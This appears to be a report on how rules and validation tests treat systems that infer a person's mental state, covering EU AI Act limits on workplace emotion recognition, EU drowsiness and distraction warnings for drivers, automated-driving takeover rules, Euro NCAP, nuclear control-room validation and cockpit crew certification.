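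Such software could check CODA's policy too. If designers entered "mental state alone must not raise automation" as a requirement, a check could find the case where traffic and task load are low and mental state is high. It could also reveal the disagreement over what happens to Light when the reading is lost. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives such rules an exact logical form that widely available reasoning software can process. A logical check can't establish whether a controller is really as stressed as the sensors indicate, or whether help would do any good.

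### EU limits on inferring emotions at work

A rule that controllers accept may still be illegal. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 proposal didn't include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

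The main guide to the ban's scope is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the guidelines aren't binding. They limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which they define broadly to include brain signals, heartbeats, eye movements, voice and typing patterns. A system that only counts aircraft or unanswered messages doesn't infer an emotion, so it shouldn't fall under the ban.

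The Act doesn't treat physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. The guidelines expressly allow systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Their treatment of stress is stricter:

| What an employer's system does | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Detects a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents | Outside the ban |
| Monitors employees' general stress levels | Not allowed on health or safety grounds |
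| Detects burnout or depression | Banned |
| Infers anxiety from stress readings, or measures boredom | Banned unless the stress or lack of concentration poses a specific danger |

The guidelines give work with dangerous machines or chemicals as examples of a specific danger. An air traffic controller's stress could plausibly qualify, since a mistake can kill people, but the guidelines don't settle that case. They also don't settle the status of mental workload, which is neither a physical state like fatigue nor one of the emotions the Act lists.

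CODA's mental-state index combines states that the law treats differently. Its designers could probably justify a fatigue reading more easily than a stress reading, but once the system merges them into one level, nobody can tell which caused a change of mode. Separate indices would make the policy easier to defend legally and to explain to controllers.

The European Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly. The purpose must be to protect life and health, not, for example, to prevent theft. Employers have to show an explicit need, limit how long they use the system and on whom, and consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. CODA's own policy makes that last condition hard to meet, because Light mode can run on traffic and task load alone. To justify adding a stress sensor, an employer would need evidence, which the workshops can't provide, that Strong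 mode makes traffic safer than Light mode does.

Employers also can't use the data for other purposes, such as assessing performance. CODA's policy allows the system to log each change of mode and the index that caused it, which helps investigators but also creates a record of a controller's mental state. Controllers also suggested alerting the supervisor, which could reveal to the person who appraises them that they had been under strain. A lawful version of CODA would have to restrict who can see this information and how they may use it. Under EU employment law, employers also have to consult workers or their representatives before introducing such a system, and individual member states may set stricter rules.

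## Legal tests for drowsy, inattentive and unavailable drivers

EU law restricts employers who want to monitor stress, but since July 2022 it has required new models of car, van, bus and truck that can exceed 70 km/h to have a system that warns a drowsy driver. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out how manufacturers must prove that the warning works before they can sell the vehicle. Other rules cover drivers who look away from the road and drivers who can no longer drive.

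### The drowsiness level that requires a warning

The legal reference for drowsiness is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Wording on the scale | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | From "extremely alert" to "neither alert nor sleepy" | Nothing |
| 6 | "Some signs of sleepiness" | Nothing |
| 7 | "Sleepy, no effort to keep awake" | It may warn |
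| 8 | "Sleepy, some effort to keep awake" | It must warn |
| 9 | "Very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep" | It must warn |

The system infers drowsiness from the driving, and manufacturers collect ratings from drivers only during validation, to check the system. A sleepy driver tends to make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in its lane varies more. Manufacturers may use other vehicle data if the data are accurate enough, and may add bodily signals as secondary evidence. However, the system must work without biometric information such as facial recognition.

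The system must switch on automatically above 70 km/h and then work normally between 65 and 130 km/h, or up to the vehicle's maximum allowed speed if that is lower. This means a driver falling asleep at 60 km/h on a country road may get no warning. The system must start monitoring within five minutes. It must work by day and night, at least on multi-lane roads with visible markings on both sides of the lane, but need not work in weather that limits its operation. The European Commission chose these conditions because drowsiness mostly occurs on long drives at constant speed, and because steering in towns varies too much for current technology to interpret.

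Drivers can mute the warnings but can't switch off the monitoring. The warnings come back the next time the car starts, although a manufacturer may first require the driver's door to have been opened or a stop of up to 15 minutes.

### The manufacturer's validation study

No machine can fully imitate a drowsy driver, so manufacturers have to use data from people, either in a simulator or on the road. At least ten participants who did not help to develop the system must each produce at least one hit or one miss. On real roads, a safety backup, such as a second driver with their own pedals, has to be ready to intervene.

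The manufacturer trains participants to use the scale and asks for a rating about every five minutes, starting no later than when they first report level 6. Each rating covers the previous five minutes. The European Commission recommends muting the car's warnings during the study, because a chime could wake the participant before the next rating.

A warning counts as a hit if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. The first hit ends that test. If a participant's rating rises to 8 or 9 without a warning, the result is normally a miss, but the manufacturer may continue for another interval and use the next rating to reconsider:

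| Successive ratings, with no warning | How the manufacturer counts them |
|---|---|
| 7, 8, 8 | A miss |
| 7, 8, 7 | A correct silence, recorded as an outlier |
| 7, 8, 6 | Discarded, because the ratings are probably unreliable |

In the second case, a participant who reported making some effort to stay awake counts as someone the system was right not to warn.

Manufacturers may replace the self-ratings with EEG recordings, measurements of how long the eyelids stay closed, another drowsiness scale, or judgements by at least three sleep experts who watch video of the participant's face. The experts must work separately and pass a test of their accuracy. Whichever method they choose, manufacturers must show that its threshold is equivalent to the required level of self-rated drowsiness on the Karolinska scale.

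The manufacturer then submits its results to a technical service, a body that tests vehicles for the approval authority. The technical service reviews the study and can ask for the raw data. It also runs at least one test that the manufacturer designed to produce a warning. The system passes when a warning appears, and the technical service may repeat a failed run twice.

### What a pass mark of 40 percent allows

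The pass mark concerns sensitivity. For each participant, the manufacturer divides hits by hits plus misses. It then averages the results across participants. The system passes if it meets either of two criteria:

- The average sensitivity is above 40 percent.
- The lower bound of the 90 percent confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20 percent. The regulation explains this as 95 percent of participants having a sensitivity above 20 percent.

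The two limits fall to 35 and 17.5 percent for tests on open roads. They rise by the same amounts if the manufacturer measures drowsiness at intervals of more than 15 minutes. Up to 30 minutes of results from the system's learning phase don't count.

If 100 drivers each became drowsy once, a system that barely met the first criterion would warn roughly 40 and miss roughly 60. One that qualified on open roads could miss 65. The European Commission set the requirements at a level it considered "realistic and attainable", given immature technology and people's varied responses to drowsiness. It prefers the second criterion because it protects drivers for whom the system works badly. A system could meet the first by detecting every case in half of the participants and none in the other half.

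The number of participants also limits what a pass can prove. Suppose ten people each produce one hit or miss on an open road, and four hits are enough to pass. A system that really catches only 25 percent of cases would pass about 22 percent of such studies.

The counting method can also make a system look more sensitive than it is. Suppose 20 participants reach level 7 and the system warns five of them. Of the other 15, ten stay at level 7 and five go on to level 8, still without a warning. The ten who stayed at level 7 count as neither hits nor misses, so the manufacturer leaves them out. That leaves five hits and five misses, a sensitivity of 50 percent, although the system warned only a quarter of the sleepy participants and nobody who had reached level 8.

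Neither criterion limits false alarms. The regulation defines false positives and generally requires manufacturers to avoid or minimise errors, but it sets no maximum rate. A system that simply chimed every five minutes would score 100 percent. The technical service should still reject it, because the manufacturer must show that the trigger is related to drowsy driving. A real but oversensitive detector would be harder to reject without a maximum rate to test it against.

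Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new vehicles for safety, tries to fill this gap for trucks. It plans to reward systems that are more sensitive than the law requires and produce few false detections.

### Whether the scale predicts dangerous driving

A legal test based on drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness protects people only if those ratings are related to danger. Anderson, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Feeling sleepy?*, tested this with 16 night-shift workers. Each drove around a closed track for two hours after a night's sleep and for another two hours after a night at work, stopping every 15 minutes to rate their sleepiness. A safety observer in the passenger seat used a second brake pedal when a crash seemed close.

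The average rating was 3.4 after sleep and 5.8 after a night shift. The researchers tested how well each rating predicted events in the next 15 minutes. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a rating followed by an event is higher than a rating not followed by one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Event in the next 15 minutes | Area under the curve | Best cut-off on the scale | Sensitivity | Specificity |
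|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer had to brake | 0.90 | 7 | 100 percent | 75 percent |
| Severe drowsiness, judged from the eyelids | 0.84 | 7 | 82 percent | 78 percent |
| Wheel crossed a lane marking | 0.65 | 5 | 54 percent | 69 percent |
| Microsleep, judged from EEG | 0.65 | 6 | 59 percent | 69 percent |

The scale predicted the most dangerous events best. Every time the observer had to brake in an emergency, the driver had reported level 7 or higher in the preceding 15 minutes. These results support a legal limit near the top of the scale, but they don't show whether it should be 7 or 8, because Anderson and colleagues give the best cut-off as 7 in their results and as 8 or more in their discussion. The observer braked in only 11 of the roughly 250 quarter-hour periods, so the perfect sensitivity is based on very few events.

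Lane crossings were harder to predict, although the regulation recommends lane position as an indicator. Participants crossed the markings 117 times after a night shift and 105 times after a night's sleep. Drivers leave their lanes for many reasons, so Anderson and colleagues suggest counting only unintentional crossings. The variability of lane position may be a better indicator than the number of crossings, but it also depends on bends, wind and habit. The pass mark may therefore be low partly because sleepiness is hard to infer from driving, rather than because the scale is faulty.

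The main objection to self-rating is that sleepy people may misjudge how sleepy they are. Earlier studies found that some people can't tell when they are about to fall asleep, and self-ratings predicted microsleeps only weakly on the track, which is consistent with this. The link between feeling sleepy and performing badly varies between people and may weaken in those who have slept too little for weeks. Answering a question every five minutes could also rouse a driver. The participants on the track had to stop the car to answer, so their ratings came from drives with regular breaks.

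Anderson and colleagues, however, cite their own earlier meta-analysis, in which ratings given while driving correlated at 0.70 with drowsiness measured from the eyes and at 0.74 with drowsiness measured from the brain. Most of the studies it covered took place in simulators or laboratories. The newer track study involved real driving, but no ordinary traffic.

A regulator could use a physiological reference instead. *Driver impairment at night and its relation to physiological sleepiness* (2008) tested one on 19 people who drove a simulator for 45 minutes. The Karolinska drowsiness score, which is separate from the self-rating scale, is the percentage of a recording that contains slow eye movements and brain waves typical of sleepiness. Lane position varied more and blinks became longer once the score reached 20 percent, and the risk of leaving the lane rose at 30 percent. The score doesn't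 depend on what drivers notice about themselves, but a regulator would still have to choose between 20 and 30 percent. The study also validated the score against lane-keeping, which depends only partly on sleepiness.

Companies that sell eye-tracking equipment have a commercial interest in this choice, because a regulator that abandoned self-rating would need another measure. Optalert, whose glasses recorded eyelid movements in the track study, sells a rival drowsiness score with a proprietary formula. The score is named after Murray Johns, who advised the researchers on their eye measurements. Clare Anderson has received industry funding through a research scheme with Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring cameras. The insurer Liberty Mutual helped to pay for the study. The study favoured self-ratings, so a wish to sell eye-based measures is unlikely to explain its result.

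### Time limits for looking away

Distraction is easier to define in law because a camera can record where a driver is looking. The EU rules are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), which became part of Regulation 2023/2590. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, a distraction warning has been compulsory for new models since July 2024 and for all new vehicles since July 2026. In March 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation 183, which is based on the EU rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

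The law treats a driver as distracted when they look too long at a defined area inside the car. This area lies more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and includes the lap, the footwells and usually the lower dashboard. It excludes the windows and a ten-degree margin around them, and normally anything more than 55 degrees to either side.

| Speed | Longest look before a warning | Distance covered at the lowest speed |
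|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres |
| 20 km/h to just under 50 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 metres |

A manufacturer may add 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions that it has declared in advance. Because the rule changes suddenly at 50 km/h, a driver at 49 km/h can look down for 82 metres before a warning is due, much farther than a driver at 50 km/h.

The time limit applies to one continuous look. An interruption of up to 50 milliseconds, such as a flick of the eyes, must not restart the count, and the manufacturer may decide to ignore longer ones. A driver who reads a phone in three-second stretches, with brief checks of the road, might therefore never trigger the warning. An earlier review for the European Commission found that drivers often alternate in this way. It found one published limit for total time with the eyes off the road, two seconds in any six, and contradictory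 limits for how long a distracting task may take. The final regulation has no limit for repeated glances.

The distraction test is much more concrete than the drowsiness test. A technical service has at least one test driver look at up to 14 places, including each knee, the passenger's seat, the glove box, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. The driver looks at each place once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. It counts as a miss if the system gives no warning within 6.5 seconds at the lower speed or 4 seconds at the higher one. Both limits include half a second for measurement error. After a miss, the driver tries the same place up to twice more, acting out a different distraction each time. If the system also misses both retests, it fails the whole test.

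The retests are generous at any single place, but the system has to pass at all of them. If all 14 places lie in the monitored area, there are 28 combinations of place and speed. A system that catches a share *p* of looks, independently each time, passes with probability

(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>)<sup>28</sup>.

A system with a 90 percent detection rate would pass 97 percent of the time, and one with a 70 percent rate would pass less than half of the time. At 40 percent, the minimum rate for drowsiness, a system would have about a one in 900 chance of passing.

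These strict rules apply to a narrow kind of case. Unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. Manufacturers must submit evidence from a representative group of drivers, but the regulation sets no pass mark for that evidence and no maximum rate of false warnings. The required warning does not cover a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else, though manufacturers may add their own way to detect this.

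### A driver who must be ready to take over

The car may switch off its distraction warnings when another system takes over all of the driving, as long as that system monitors the driver appropriately. UN Regulation 157 governs such systems, known as automated lane-keeping systems, on motorways and similar roads. The regulation, adopted in 2020, originally limited them to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

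While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road but must be able to take over when prompted. The relevant state is therefore availability. Someone watching a film may be available, but someone asleep isn't, even if their face is towards the road.

Under the regulation, the car must assume the driver is unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each indicated availability within the last 30 seconds. Possible signs include blinking, keeping the eyes open, deliberately moving the head or body, and using a control that only the driver operates. The manufacturer chooses the signs and must document why they are suitable. Requiring two signs makes it less likely that a sleeping driver's twitch will count as availability.

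If fewer than two signs are present, or if the car can no longer monitor two, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. After at most 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must ask the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take control at any point. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt, the car issues the transition demand without the first warning.

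Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after showing both signs, and each step takes as long as the rules normally allow:

| Time after the last signs | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The car classifies the driver as unavailable and gives a warning |
| 45 seconds | It asks the driver to take over |
| 49 seconds | The demand has become more insistent |
| 55 seconds | It may begin to stop |

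At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. It is already steering, braking and keeping its distance, so the delay is less dangerous than it would be if the driver were steering. The slow sequence gives an available driver several chances to respond before the car stops in traffic.

CODA, the air traffic control assistant, reduces automation when its reading of the controller's mental state is doubtful, because the controller is presumably there to do the work. A self-driving car that can't confirm its driver is available can't safely hand back control, so it has to keep driving until the driver responds or the car has stopped.

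### Euro NCAP's unresponsive driver

When a person suddenly becomes ill or falls asleep while driving, the car has much less time to respond. The current version of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (version 1.2, July 2026) awards points to cars that can take over in this situation. The rating is voluntary (European Transport Safety Council, *Euro NCAP*, 2026), so a car without this function can still be legal.

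The protocol divides sleepiness and loss of response into four states and defines each one. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) adds suggested rates of detection and false alerts.

| State | Definition | Suggested detection | Suggested limit on false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Above level 7 on the Karolinska scale, or an equivalent | 40 percent | One in 2 hours |
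| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 40 percent | One in 100 hours |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | 40 percent | One in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | 60 percent | One in 1,000 hours |

The limit for drowsiness also covers alerts for impairment by alcohol or drugs. Manufacturers may use other means to identify an unresponsive driver sooner.

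For the first three states, a warning alone earns 0.5 of the 2 points available. The other 1.5 are for an intervention short of a full takeover. For example, the car may give collision warnings or brake at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, and intervene more readily to keep the car in lane. At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds. The driver's state changes the threshold of another safety system, but the car still brakes only when it detects something ahead. A mistaken drowsiness reading therefore does little harm if the road is clear.

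A car gets both points for handling an unresponsive driver only if it has an emergency function that slows it to a safe stop or to below 10 km/h, while staying in lane and keeping its distance from traffic ahead. A warning alone earns no points. The car may stop in its own lane, a slower lane, on the hard shoulder or in an emergency area. The function must start within five seconds of a distinct warning and ends when the driver responds. These are 2 of the 30 points for driver engagement, which also covers the design of buttons and screens.

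If a driver's eyes close at 130 km/h, the car can wait six seconds to classify the driver as unresponsive and up to five more to intervene, by which time it may have travelled almost 400 metres. Under the earlier definitions, however, it can identify sleep after three seconds and strengthen its lane support before those eleven seconds are up.

The protocol also covers the repeated glances that EU law leaves out. A driver counts as distracted after looking away from the road for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period, although manufacturers may propose a different rule.

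Laboratories check the emergency function once under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026). An alert test driver either closes their eyes for at least 13 seconds or looks at their lap for at least 14, and continues until the car has finished intervening. The driver wears a randomly selected cap, hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. Passing shows that the car can recognise the prescribed behaviour and respond in time, but provides less evidence about medical emergencies. For example, a driver having a seizure may keep their eyes open and on the road, which meets neither of the standard definitions.

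Euro NCAP assesses drowsiness detection mainly from a dossier supplied by the manufacturer, though it may investigate further. A test driver also drives every rated car on public roads and notes irrelevant alerts, such as a drowsiness warning when the driver feels fully alert. Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw a feature's points if drivers would have serious trouble accepting it.

### Proof required for a warning and for a takeover

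Euro NCAP's guidance values fit the earlier calculations, in which a takeover needs stronger evidence than a warning. The suggested limit on false alerts is 500 times as strict for an unresponsive driver as for a drowsy one. Euro NCAP states that these values are recommendations, not pass criteria.

| Rule | Strongest response | Evidence of detection | Binding limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
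| EU drowsiness rule | Warning | At least ten people, with average sensitivity above 40 percent or the alternative criterion | None |
| EU distraction rule | Warning | Checks at up to 14 places and two speeds | None |
| UN Regulation 157 | Stopping the car | The manufacturer's reasons for its chosen signs and times | None for driver availability |
| Euro NCAP, unresponsive driver | Stopping the car | Manufacturer's dossier and one spot check | None |

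Neither takeover rule has a statistical pass mark for detecting the driver's state like the one for drowsiness warnings, though Euro NCAP had considered one. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024), a draft of the current rules, required a car to detect 80 percent of unresponsive drivers to earn most of the points and 90 percent to earn them all. For drowsiness, the figures were 40 and 60 percent. Euro NCAP now only asks manufacturers to report their detection rates, and has lowered the figure for unresponsive drivers to a suggested 60 percent.

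The takeover rules are stricter in other ways. They use conditions that are easier to observe, such as six seconds with closed eyes, and they require the car to warn the driver before it stops. Someone wrongly classified as unresponsive can cancel the takeover by responding, so a false detection will often cause nothing worse than an alarming noise. That protection is weaker for a driver who is awake but startled or confused, and it doesn't protect the driver behind if the car has already started to brake.

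At a rate of one false alert in 1,000 hours, a million cars each driving 300 hours a year would produce 300,000 false alerts annually. The guidance suggests that manufacturers record 30 to 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and the same at night to measure false alerts. That is enough to check the drowsiness figure, since even the minimum total of 60 hours would contain about 30 false alerts at the suggested rate. It is far too little to check the takeover figure, because a manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours without a false alert to be 95 percent confident of meeting it. The maximum total of 200 hours without a false alert would only show that the rate was probably below 15 in 1,000 hours.

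## Validating the whole system in nuclear control rooms and cockpits

Driver-monitoring tests check whether a car detects one person's state and responds in time. In a nuclear control room or an airliner, several people share the work, follow written procedures and tell each other what they are doing. When automation takes over a task, it changes the whole crew's work, so even a perfect measure of workload can't establish that the takeover is safe.

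Suppose a detector identifies 90 percent of the periods in which a reactor operator is overloaded. The system then offers to take over control of the water level, and the crew accepts 80 percent of the time. In 95 percent of the accepted cases, the water level was part of the problem. If these illustrative rates are independent, the operator gets useful help in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 68 percent of overloaded periods. Validating the detector alone would measure only the 90 percent detection rate.

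The takeover can also cause new errors that a more accurate detector would not prevent. In many control rooms, a supervisor reads out each step of a procedure, and an operator carries it out and confirms it. If automation opens a valve during this exchange, the supervisor may order a step that the automation has already done. The operator may also assume the automation has done a step that it left to the crew.

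### Testing the crew, procedures and automation together

The nuclear industry looks for such problems through integrated system validation, in which crews handle realistic events in a simulator of the finished control room. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set out its expectations in a 2012 review manual. The applicant runs the tests, and NRC staff review them. The participants should be the plant's own operators or people with similar qualifications, not members of the design team. They use the real procedures, and the simulator has to closely match the control room's displays and controls and the plant's behaviour.

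Nobody can test every possible event, so the applicant selects a sample. The sample should include normal operation, equipment failures, accidents, and failures of the displays and automation. Some scenarios should also make the work harder, for example through sudden changes in workload or a night shift.

The applicant sets the pass criteria before the tests. Some come from engineering requirements, such as a minimum water level. Others come from comparison with an existing control room, results for many similar systems, or expert judgement.

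O'Hara and Higgins propose a framework of measures for adaptive automation, ranging from the plant's performance to the crew's teamwork. The examples here apply it to the automation that takes over control of the water level.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Plant functions | Does the reactor core stay cooled? |
| Tasks | How long does the crew take to start a backup pump? |
| Monitoring and situation awareness | Do the operators notice when the automation fails? |
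| Planning and carrying out a response | Does the crew choose a workable response and complete it? |
| Managing the interface | How much time do the automation's own screens take up? |
| Workload | How do the operators rate it on the NASA-TLX? |
| Teamwork | Does everyone know who controls the water level, and do they trust the automation too much or too little? |

Keeping the core cooled matters most, but O'Hara and Higgins point out that success on this measure doesn't show how the crew achieved it. A crew that barely understood the situation might succeed once and fail the next time. The measures lower in the table help predict such failures, although workload is hard to use as a pass criterion because different instruments can give different results.

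The result of a comparison with another control room also depends on which one the applicant chooses. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation is likely to reduce workload compared with manual control but increase it compared with fixed automation. The same system could therefore pass when compared with an old manual control room but fail when compared with a newer one with fixed automation.

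The sample of scenarios also has to exercise the trigger. If the crew never becomes busy enough to set it off, the applicant has validated an ordinary control room. At a minimum, the tests would need to include:

- an overloaded crew that gets help
- a busy crew that is coping but gets help anyway
- an overloaded crew that the detector misses
- a sensor that fails while the automation has the task
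- automation that fails and returns the task at a bad moment

Few crews are available for such tests, so a successful result is limited evidence. If six crews all handled a scenario safely, the true success rate could still be as low as 61 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate exceeds 90 percent would take 29 crews, all of them successful. Partly for this reason, a good validation also draws on earlier tests. Participants in a 2015 workshop organised by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, stressed testing in phases from early in the design. O'Hara and Higgins report that IEEE, a professional engineering body, was developing guidance for this approach.

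### The NRC's criteria for adaptive automation

Before validation, NRC staff can check the design against five criteria for adaptive automation.

| Criterion | What it could mean for the water level |
|---|---|
| The roles of people and machine are defined in advance | Either the operator or the automation has the whole task, with no improvised mixtures |
| Operators have controls for changing the automation | One control hands over the task and takes it back |
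| If the automation can change without a request, operators get notice and enough time to override it | A message appears before the takeover |
| Operators can see what triggered the change and what is now different | The message names the unanswered alarms that caused it |
| The system confirms the change | The display shows that the automation now has the task |

According to O'Hara and Higgins, the first criterion reduces the work of keeping track of changes by limiting the number of possible arrangements. The third is meant to prevent surprises, and the fifth to prevent confusion over who is responsible.

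The criteria include no figure for how much time is "adequate" for an override, and no threshold for invoking automation. Validation can help set both. If crews need between 4 and 12 seconds to notice and judge the message, a five-second notice would be too short for the slower ones, even if the average crew took less than five. The designers could lengthen the notice, but they would then have to show that the plant can tolerate the delay.

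### When the results conflict

A validation can produce hundreds of results that don't all agree. In 2015, Skraaning and Strand proposed a procedure for judging them, which O'Hara and Higgins describe. After analysing the individual measures, the team compiles the results for every crew, operator and scenario. It looks for patterns that several measures support, decides how much each kind of performance matters for safety, and tries to explain the contradictions. It then considers how far weaknesses in the simulator, the scenarios, the training or the statistics could have affected the findings.

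Two of their instructions matter especially for adaptive automation. The team has to examine the worst performance as well as the average, and it has to ask which measures predict behaviour beyond the scenarios it tested. Suppose six crews face the same pump failure with and without adaptive help:

| Result | Without help | With adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| Crews that kept the core cooled | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
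| Average NASA-TLX score | 62 | 51 |
| Average time to start the backup pump | 80 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Slowest time (limit 120 seconds) | 95 seconds | 140 seconds |

The adaptive system did better on average, but one crew exceeded the limit, and the team would have to find out why. If the crew thought the automation would start the pump, and recordings show that two other crews briefly made the same assumption, the delay points to a design flaw that a lower workload rating can't compensate for. If a simulator fault caused the delay, the team could fix the fault and repeat the test.

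Such judgements could let a team explain away inconvenient results. Setting pass criteria in advance limits this. Under the NRC's approach, the applicant has to resolve any failure on a pass-or-fail measure before the design counts as validated, however good the other results are.

### A safety case for acting on overload

Skraaning and Strand compare their procedure to building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. They cite Britain's nuclear regulator, which expects a safety case to assess the hazards, define limits and conditions for operation, and identify adequate safety measures.

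Take the claim that "automation may take over the water level when the crew is overloaded". A safety case would divide it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "Overloaded" is a definite state in which crews start to miss safety tasks | Simulator runs with rising demands | Crews reach that state at different readings, and the measures disagree |
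| The detector recognises the state | Error rates for new crews on other days | The error rates depend on how researchers label overload |
| Taking over this task relieves the crew | Comparison with the same help at other times | Few crews are available |
| The crew knows who has the task and can take it back | Validation in the full simulator | Rare misunderstandings may not appear |
| A wrong, late or missing takeover leaves the plant safe | Fault analysis and tests with deliberate failures | Some combinations of failures go untested |
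| All this remains true in service | Logs and incident reports | Crews may come to rely on the help |

The first claim is the weakest, because the detector's error rates mean little unless overload is a definite state. If it isn't, the case could include a figure for every claim and still not show that the automation acts when people need it.

Designers can avoid this problem by removing "overloaded" from the main claim. They could write instead that automation may take over control of the water level when five alarms have gone unacknowledged for a minute. The first claim is then unnecessary, and the second only requires the system to count alarms correctly. The third can be tested directly in a simulator by measuring whether crews control the plant better when the automation acts on that condition. Designers can also choose a task that the automation could take over at any time without harm,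 so that less depends on the detector.

### The "Third Pilot"

Cahill and Callari proposed a safety-case method for cockpits in 2015. As O'Hara and Higgins describe it, developers start with the underlying concepts, set out the specific case, design the system and then show its benefits. They test requirements first, then simple prototypes and finally the complete system in realistic scenarios. The case has to cover pilots' workload, how well they understand the automation, how they share work with it and how they recover from errors. O'Hara and Higgins consider the approach promising but note that Cahill and Callari describe it only in general terms.

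The method came from research on an assistant, which Cahill, Callari and colleagues (2016) describe in *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* as a virtual crew member. The assistant tracks the pilots' eyes, gestures and head movements to infer their workload, stress and mental state, and also assesses risks to the flight. When the pilots are overloaded, it proposes moving tasks to the automation, and they must approve each change. It may override them only in critical situations such as pilot incapacitation.

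The researchers found that interpreting a reading requires knowing the crew's circumstances. Frequent blinking might mean little in a pilot starting a series of duties on a familiar route, but more in one finishing a series on an unfamiliar route. They also worried that pilots would be reluctant to tell the system about their condition if investigators could later use the record against them.

Eight people took part in the first round of simulator tests and 12 in the second. Each crew of two spent two days on training, simulated flights, interviews and workshops. Separately, experts estimated that the concept could reduce the probability of fatal accidents by 43 percent. They judged how it would change the likelihood of events in a risk model with 425 basic events, such as individual errors and failures.

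The 43 percent figure is an expert forecast about a fully developed concept, whereas the people in the simulator used an early set of tools. A safety case that combined the two would rely on one system for evidence of use and another for evidence of benefit. In another exercise, all 19 participants thought the assistant would have significantly helped prevent the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. But they already knew how the accident happened, and they weren't testing whether the assistant would have recognised the problem in time.

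### Certifying a flight crew without a workload limit

Aircraft regulators have to decide when two pilots would have too much to do, and they manage it without a numerical limit. Under section 25.1523 of the US regulations for large aircraft, the minimum crew must be sufficient for safe operation, taking into account each person's workload. An appendix lists six functions that make up the work: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and other systems, and making command decisions. It then lists ten factors to consider:

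1. How easily the crew can reach and use the controls
2. How noticeable the instruments and warnings are, and how well they guide the response
3. The number, urgency and complexity of procedures
4. The degree and duration of concentrated mental and physical effort, in normal flight and in emergencies
5. How much monitoring the aircraft's systems need en route
6. Tasks that take someone away from their station
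7. How far automation isolates faults or switches to backups by itself
8. The work of communication and navigation
9. The chance that one emergency will lead to others
10. The incapacitation of a pilot, where the rules require at least two

The fourth factor comes closest to mental workload, but the regulation sets no limit on its degree or duration. The FAA's 1993 guidance recommends comparing the new aircraft with one already proven in service. The manufacturer analyses the tasks in both, and pilots then fly the new aircraft in realistic conditions, including bad weather, dense traffic, system failures and an incapacitated colleague.

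Suppose that, after an engine failure, pilots of the accepted aircraft need 50 seconds for work they must finish within 70. If pilots of the new aircraft need 45 seconds for the same work and find it no harder, the regulator can accept the new aircraft without deciding whether 60 seconds would have been too much. The regulator relies on the older aircraft's years of service instead of a measured red line.

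Comparing a new aircraft with an accepted predecessor becomes less reliable as the two become less alike. An aircraft that moves tasks between pilots and automation according to its estimate of the pilots' workload has no accepted predecessor that can fail in the same ways. Regulators could compare it with a cockpit in which the automation is always on or always off, but they would also have to test what happens during a transfer of tasks and after a mistaken one. Total workload might fall over a flight even though the transfers added work at the busiest moments.

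### EASA's guidance on sharing authority with AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI systems by their relationship with the user. Level 0 systems process information without a link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

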